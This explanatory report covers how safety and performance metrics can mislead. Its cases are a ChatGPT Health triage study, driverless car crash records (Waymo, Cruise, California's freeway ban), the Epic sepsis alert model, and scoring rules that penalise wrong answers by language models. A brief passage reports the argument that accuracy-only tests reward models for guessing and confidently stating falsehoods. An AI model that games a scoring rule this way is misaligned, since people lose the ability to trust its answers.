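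It also helps to report each group's performance, not just the gap between groups, because a developer can close the gap by making the system worse for the group it served best without improving it for anyone else.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its advice on how urgently to seek care. *Nature Medicine* published their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in February 2026. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without test results and examination findings. They presented each of the resulting 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble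 getting care, which produced 960 responses.

Three doctors decided the right level of urgency from clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had a single correct answer, with these results.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
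| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Accuracy was highest at the middle levels and lowest at both extremes. In the other half of the vignettes, two neighbouring levels were acceptable, and the chatbot chose one of them about 96% of the time. Its accuracy over all 960 responses was therefore about 81%, which does not show that it failed to send half of the emergencies to hospital.

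Some reports misread the study's accuracy rates as error rates. The abstract, reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, puts "(35%)" and "(48%)" after a phrase about dangerous failures. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) accordingly called the system most error-prone in the two groups these figures describe, and repeated the figures. The paper's supplement shows that both are accuracy rates, so the error rates were about 65% and 52%.

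The 52% (33 of 64 responses) is an average over two very different scenarios. The chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a later check of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery), it got all 128 responses right. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the chatbot recognised classic emergencies but struggled when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop.

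One reviewer objected in the *Peer Review File* that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because most of the variations hardly changed the answers. A standard formula for the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of responses per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. The emergency results consist of 64 responses, 32 for each of two scenarios. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as four independent cases.

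The results for race show the limits of a small sample. Among urgent cases with one correct answer, the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference was not significant, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of such an error for Black patients could be anywhere from about half to more than seven times those for white patients. The researchers told reviewers that the lack of a significant difference did not demonstrate equal treatment. By contrast, a friend or relative who played down the symptoms had a clear effect in cases with two acceptable answers, raising the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. This effect held after a correction for eight comparisons.

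Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked whether a banner linking to a crisis line appeared when users described suicidal thoughts. It appeared in only 41 of 224 responses, with no clear relation to how serious the risk was. In one scenario, the banner appeared every time the message contained no laboratory results, but never when the message included normal results.

The chatbot's own confidence didn't help identify errors, averaging 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Similarly, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency.

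### Why a stress test does not give a rate for ordinary use

The researchers chose difficult cases and had no data on real conversations. Suppose 1,000 of every million users describe an emergency. If all of them resembled the asthma scenario, the chatbot would give 875 of them advice that was not urgent enough. If they all resembled the textbook emergencies, the expected number would be close to zero. The study can't establish where the real number lies between these figures, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how common each kind of emergency is among users.

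OpenAI made a similar objection. It welcomed the research but told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect typical use of the product, which the company continually updates. According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI added that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. The test allowed one message and required one of four letters in reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that real users, whose descriptions are messier, would probably fare no better. That is plausible, but a follow-up question could also reveal the missing fact that makes a case an emergency.

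In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the same 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, gender and circumstances. With the original prompt, the models got 82% right overall and gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the four emergency vignettes. That figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but it was 21% when they asked for a single letter in reply to the same rewritten messages.

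All the errors in the free-text answers were recommendations to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and on the symptom-only cases the models typically recommended a same-day visit. Many answers also advised going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or symptoms returned. Two language models then reduced this advice to one letter. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers disagreed that the asthma case required the emergency department. If a visit within 24–48 hours were acceptable there, only the five ketoacidosis errors would remain of the original 33.

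Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, so their replication does not clear it. They also relied on one doctor's review, whereas three doctors had used guidelines to set the original labels. Their results still show that the 52% figure depends heavily on two scenarios and the answer format. The asthma vignette without test results was a problem in every format, which makes that result the most worth following up. The researchers recommend testing models in conversations with scripted patient replies, so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice.

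## How much driving shows that a driverless car is safe

A company can test a driverless car by driving it and counting what goes wrong. It has to choose what to count, how far to drive and which human drivers to compare the car with. Minor events happen often enough to measure within months but reveal little about deaths. Deaths are so rare that a fleet may have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

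### Miles per disengagement

For about a decade, the best-known measure was the disengagement, a switch from automated to human driving because of a failure or for safety. From 2014, California required every company testing automated cars on its public roads to report its disengagements each year. Many people read a company's test miles per disengagement as a safety score. The figure was public, and each disengagement looked like a crash that a human had prevented. Companies could also use it to track their progress without waiting for injuries.

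The score depended heavily on the company's own judgement. The definition in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counted a takeover if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. If a driver took the wheel because a cyclist wobbled, one company might report it and another might leave it out because it decided that the car would have coped. Like other proxy metrics, the score could also improve without the product improving. A company that told its test drivers to wait longer before stepping in would record fewer disengagements and run more dangerous tests.

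Easy routes also raised the score. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs and one every 1,000 miles downtown. If it drives 100,000 miles, 90% of them in the suburbs, it will have about 14.5 disengagements, or one every 6,900 miles. With 90% of the miles downtown, the same car will have about 90, or one every 1,100 miles.

The score also did not reflect severity. In October 2021, a tiny rounding error shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai test car, and the car hit a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. In a ranking by miles per disengagement, that shutdown counts the same as a precautionary takeover on an empty road. A dangerous failure that nobody noticed in time would not count as a disengagement.

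California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, did not endorse such rankings. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation, as well as commercial service, which is how most of the public encounters these cars.

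### What California collects instead

California dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists new measures including system failures, immobilisations, hard braking, miles travelled and wider crash reporting.

| Report | What triggers it | When it applies |
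|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely | Testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | A car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), slowing by more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
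| System failure | A malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Testing and commercial service |
| Miles travelled | All driving | Testing and commercial service |

The braking thresholds leave much less to a company's judgement than the old definition did, although companies still decide what counts as a system failure. Companies must report how long an immobilised car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether any of their other cars stopped at the same time. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had until now learned of such stops only from social media and news reports.

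Hard braking is still an ambiguous measure, because a car may brake hard to avoid a child or may do so for a plastic bag and needlessly risk being hit from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. But a car that brakes for neither the bag nor the child records no braking event, so a low count is reassuring only if the crash count is also low. The 35 mph threshold also excludes many city streets, where pedestrians are most common.

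### What a record without failures proves

Even good proxies can mislead, so an evaluator might prefer to count deaths, hoping to find none. But it is hard to know how many miles without a death are enough to show that the car is safe.

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

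(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians often call this zero-failure bound the rule of three. If n trials pass without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that any higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. So if none of the million users in an A/B test dies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 deaths per million.

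In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They took the death rate on American roads as 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

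If someone does die during the test, the car has to drive further to show that its death rate is below the human one.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A driverless car can be much safer than a human driver and still fail the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A death during the test is therefore weak evidence that a car is more dangerous than a human driver.

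The bound also shows that a short test can prove little. California's new rules require a light vehicle to complete 50,000 miles at each stage of testing before the company can move to the next. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, according to the estimate Waymo uses for its own cities, or about 0.19 in 50,000 miles. An ordinary driver would therefore have an 83% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. Meeting the mileage requirement cannot establish that a system is safer than a person, though the requirement can expose a very bad system. The rules sensibly also require a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe.

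Large fleets have made the RAND target of 275 million miles much easier to reach. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 271 million by the end of June. At roughly 50 million miles a quarter, the company can drive 275 million miles in about 16 months.

### When a whole fleet fails at once

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but one event can disrupt many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping in the road. The California State Assembly reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The cars later completed their trips, and Waymo updated the software to handle dark traffic lights better.

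These failures were correlated because one cause affected many cars at once. Correlation can make failures easier for a test to miss. In one hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping on any given day. In a second fleet of the same size, every car stops on one day out of 1,000, and none stop on the other days. Both fleets average one stop a day. A 100-day test would record about 100 stops in the first fleet but would have a 90% chance of recording none in the second.

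If the test of the second fleet recorded no stops in 100,000 car-days, it would still contain only 100 independent trials, one for each day, because the cars fail together. The upper bound on the rate would be 3 in 100 days, so the whole fleet might still stop as often as once a month. The owner would be wrong to count each car-day as a separate trial and claim a rate below 3 in 100,000.

Correlated failures can also do more harm than the same number spread over a year. One stalled taxi is a nuisance that a remote operator can deal with, but hundreds stalling at once can overwhelm the operators and block roads just when fire engines and ambulances need them.

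The bound also assumes constant conditions. If only 1% of 275 million miles without a death were driven in fog, the record would include 2.75 million foggy miles, and the bound for fog alone would be about 109 deaths per 100 million miles, 100 times the national average. The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, so even an excellent record there is weak evidence about a winter in Minneapolis.

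Finally, the calculation treats every mile as a test of the same car. Companies change their software often, and miles driven before an update are less relevant to the current version. If a company spread 275 million miles without a death equally over ten releases, the latest release would have only 27.5 million miles, and its bound would be 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a similar warning from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT.

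Waymo defends combining data from different software releases by pointing out that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Recent driving also makes up most of the total, and the company evaluates each new release separately before launch. This is a good defence of using the combined data to judge whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far, but it is less convincing for judging whether last week's update introduced a new fault.

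### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has already driven enough miles to measure its injury rate. In September 2026 it published results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault, and compares the rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

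| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

This is the strongest case for aggregate metrics of the settings discussed so far. Waymo measures harm directly, the people hurt include pedestrians and other drivers, and the record is long enough that the injury result is very unlikely to be chance. Other researchers can check the counts because the data come from crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

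Even the result for serious crashes is robust, although it depends on very few events. A 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, implies that Waymo had 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. With a count of 3, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. At the upper end, Waymo's rate would still be about 85% below the benchmark. Waymo marks severity as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time, so it may have missed some serious crashes. If it had missed three, the reduction would still be about 90%.

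The gains vary a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the predicted 169, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Reducing them further may depend partly on how the cars brake, which is one reason for California to collect braking data.

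Waymo's count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers leave out untouched vehicles too. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results would not show it if two other cars collided while avoiding a Waymo that stopped suddenly, or if someone died because a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance.

### How to build a human benchmark

A percentage reduction in crashes depends as much on the human crash rate as on the driverless car's. To estimate the human rate, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and estimates of total miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.

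They then scale up the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, which would not change the conclusion. The researchers do not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to Waymo.

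The next adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do half their driving in each. Their average is 4. If a robotaxi company does 80% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. Using the citywide average of 4 would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. The researchers apply this method to small areas of each city, but they cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

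A more basic mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either car, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. An evaluator should check that any other company or critic does the same.

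The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it right for estimating how robotaxis affect road safety today, but a passenger may want to know whether the car is safer than a sober, attentive person. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. The closest evidence comes from insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars, which have better safety features. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the people driving them may also be drunk or distracted.

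Some robotaxi trips are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%.

### An independent check and its exception in Austin

Waymo produced these results itself, which makes a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared federal reports of automated-vehicle crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

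Robotaxi companies must report even small scrapes, so the researchers had to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, for example, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined counted, including 64 in which a Waymo was driving itself with no human on standby. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. If the researchers had wrongly excluded another 64 driverless Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would double to about 2.56, still 37% below the human rate.

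Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin.

IIHS notes that the Austin sample was relatively small because Waymo only began limited operation there in 2024. A result from such a small sample can easily be due to chance. If human drivers would have had 3 crashes over the same distance and Waymo also had 3, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the human rate to nearly three times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. The early result was a good reason to keep monitoring Waymo's crashes in Austin, but it is not good evidence that the cars are dangerous there now.

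In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction in crashes, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Both could be right, because their methods differ. IIHS included crashes without injuries and stopped at 2024, whereas Waymo's figure runs to mid-2026 and is adjusted for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive. A report that quotes only one of these percentages should state the outcome, period and benchmark behind it.

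TechSpot adds that a higher share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. This could mean that the cars drive worse at night, or just that people take more taxis then, and the share alone doesn't show which.

None of this evidence transfers to other companies. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteered its driverless miles during the period IIHS studied. The study found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but their crash rates can't be calculated without mileage. California's new mileage reports should fill that gap within the state. IIHS also concluded that the current data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion as it happens.

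### What the record reveals about deaths

Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo over that distance, the zero-failure bound would put the upper limit on its death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. One death would raise that limit to 1.75, and two to 2.3.

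Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to detect a difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. According to the California State Assembly, NHTSA had received reports of two deaths across all companies between 2021 and June 2026.

With such small numbers, the conclusion can depend on a crash that the robotaxi did little to cause. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas that August after, according to police, another car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count of fatal crashes regardless of fault would include this one. Counting this way is sensible when there are hundreds of injuries, because the human data include similar cases, but when the expected number of deaths is three, a single case can change the result.

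RAND's national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's results cover city streets. A fair comparison would need the rate of fatal crashes on the streets where Waymo's cars drive.

The large fall in serious injuries is still good evidence that deaths have probably fallen too, because most things that make an ordinary crash fatal, such as high speed or a late reaction, also make serious injuries more likely. The inference is weaker for unusual failures, such as entering a closed freeway lane at full speed, because the first person hurt might be a road worker who is killed.

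### One crash that ended a robotaxi service

Cruise, which General Motors owned, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until 2 October 2023. That night a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again, dragging her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

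In a table of crash rates, this crash counts as a single injury crash that a human driver started. It deserved far more weight because it showed that a Cruise car could drive off with a person underneath it.

The alleged concealment also contributed to the revocation, so the case is only partly an example of severity outweighing an average. Concealment can also make averages less reliable, because crash statistics for driverless cars rely on reports from the companies that run them. If a company hides the worst part of one crash, regulators have reason to doubt the rest of its record.

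### Why California took Waymo off the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but paused them the following May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the problem (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The recall report includes more than a dozen incursions, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo updated the software, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return of freeway rides on 29 July.

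On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris. Potter describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman, who called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. He said this had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective action in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

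Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions", according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance, and said its service on surface streets remained safe. Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

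Waymo's average and the DMV's order are consistent. The average covers surface streets, while the order covers freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a comparison. The average also counts injuries that have already happened, whereas the DMV acted on a hazard that had not yet injured anyone. Even if Waymo added freeway crashes to its results, a crash that killed a road worker would raise its count of serious crashes only from 3 to 4 and lower the reduction from 95% to 93%. Several people, and perhaps many, would have to die before a regulator could detect the problem from the average.

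The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that the incursions were harmless. There were at least 16 incursions, counting more than a dozen before the recall and three in November. If nobody was hurt in any of them, the chance of an injury each time could still be as high as about 17%, the 95% upper confidence bound from solving (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05. "Isolated" is also an unconvincing description of three cars entering one closure. If each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of entering it, all three would do so once in a billion closures. The cars more likely had the same flaw, met the same misleading road layout, or both.

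A reasonable objection to the ban is that it could cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways too, because it sends passengers back to human drivers. Longer routes on local streets also add miles where crashes are usually more frequent. No published freeway crash rate exists to test this argument, and whatever the average is, the DMV was responding to a known fault that one attempted repair had failed to fix. The order was also narrow. Before April 2026, the DMV's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a whole permit. The new rules let it restrict one type of road, so Waymo could keep providing more than half a million rides a week elsewhere.

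To return to freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Nearly all freeway miles contain neither, so the relevant measure is encounters with closures rather than total miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 10,000 closures, Waymo would need about 30,000 independent encounters in which no car enters the closure. Ten cars passing the same row of cones in one night would count as little more than one independent encounter.

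## Weighting errors by their cost

The dispute over Waymo's freeway rides was partly about how much a possible death should count against a good average. An evaluator can make that judgement explicit by assigning a cost to each kind of error. These costs can reverse a ranking by accuracy, as in the earlier example of the system that never raises an alarm. They also determine how high a risk must be before a system should raise an alarm.

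### When to raise an alarm

Suppose a patient has a probability p of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without an alarm, the expected cost is p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. With an alarm, it is (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the cheaper choice if

p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) extends this to cases where correct decisions also have costs. A correct sepsis alarm, for example, still leads to tests and antibiotics, so M should be the extra cost of missing a case compared with catching it, and F the extra cost of a false alarm compared with leaving a healthy patient alone.

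A system that weights errors by their cost will often act against the more likely possibility. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Standard learning methods instead maximise accuracy, which amounts to using a probability threshold of 50%.

The rule requires correct probabilities, which depend on the base rate. If developers train a model on equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis, it might estimate a patient's risk at 60%, or odds of 1.5. In a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, the correct odds are 1.5 × 7/93, or about 0.11. The patient's real risk is then about 10%, which could be too low for an alarm.

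### Net benefit

Doctors may find it easier to name the lowest risk they would act on than to put a price on a missed case. Vickers and Elkin used this idea in 2006 to develop decision curve analysis, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains. If t is the lowest risk at which a doctor would act, then t = F / (F + M), and a false alarm is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss. For n patients,

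net benefit = correct alarms / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

A doctor who would act on a 10% risk accepts up to nine false alarms for each case caught, so net benefit counts each false alarm as minus one-ninth of a correct one. A system that never raises an alarm has a net benefit of zero. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* notes that the highest possible net benefit is the base rate. A system reaches it only by catching every case without a false alarm. To be useful, a system must have a higher net benefit than either never raising an alarm or raising one for every patient, because a hospital can do either without buying software.

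AUC does not weight errors by their cost. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The model with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) predicted risks that did not match the observed rates very well, so AUC alone could not show which model would lead to better decisions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when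 a doctor intervened, so the model partly learned to predict what doctors had already noticed.

With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model's accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 93.4% for never alerting. When they are judged by net benefit, which of the two is better depends on t. The next table shows net benefit per 1,000 stays, calculated for this report by applying the formula to the study's counts.

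| Lowest risk worth acting on (t) | False alarms worth accepting per case caught | Epic alert | Alert for everyone | No alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 18.7 | 47.3 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 0 |
| 8% | 11.5 | 8.1 | −14.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.2 | −37.4 | 0 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −6.2 | −98.4 | 0 |

By this calculation, the alert is the best of the three options only if t is between about 5.4% and 12.1%. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of patients without an alert (1,709 of 31,484), so a hospital that would act on a lower risk than that should check them too. It occurred in 12.1% of patients with an alert (843 of 6,971), so a hospital that would act only on a higher risk should switch the alert off. The alert therefore suits a hospital whose limit is between about 8 and 18 patients checked for each case found.

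Epic disputed the study. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's statement that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net". Epic said a higher threshold would suit attending doctors and nurses, and that each health system should set thresholds for each type of user. This is reasonable and fits how net benefit is supposed to work. A full decision curve would vary the alert threshold along with t. The table keeps it at 6, so other thresholds might do better at other values of t. But a higher threshold could only add to the 67% of sepsis cases that the model already missed.

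Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and triggered an alert but did not receive antibiotics in time. If doctors learned nothing new from the other 660 correct alerts, and those alerts count as neither a benefit nor a harm, using the alert is better than having no alert only for t below 2.9% (183 / (183 + 6,128)). A hospital would have to accept about 33 false alarms for each useful alert.

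### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13–26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7–14% of the original's.

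The new version is useful to a wider range of hospitals. At Michigan, about 2% of patients without an alert and 13% of those with one had sepsis, so the alert is better than both alternatives for any t between those figures. At Oregon Health & Science University, the range is about 3% to 26%. Yet never alerting would still be more accurate at all four health systems, because alerts can raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. At Michigan, the new version's accuracy was about 82%, compared with 96% for never alerting.

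Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded from the 60% figure patients who developed sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there. The score needed to catch 60% also varied from 14 to 37 between health systems, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

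*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the sepsis model averaged an AUC of 0.65, below the range Epic had given. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models and that Wong and colleagues had since validated the current one. That is a fair defence of the current model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

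### Penalties for wrong answers

Tests of language models can use the same method to discourage guessing. Under plain accuracy, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models still confidently state falsehoods after training that should reduce them. It proposes that tests state the penalty for an error in their instructions. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" still scores zero, answering raises a model's expected score when its probability of being right is above k / (1 + k). To reward answers only above a confidence of t, a test must set the penalty at t / (1 − t), the same weight as in net benefit.

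The testing firm Artificial Analysis subtracts one point for each wrong answer in its AA-Omniscience test, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions. Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

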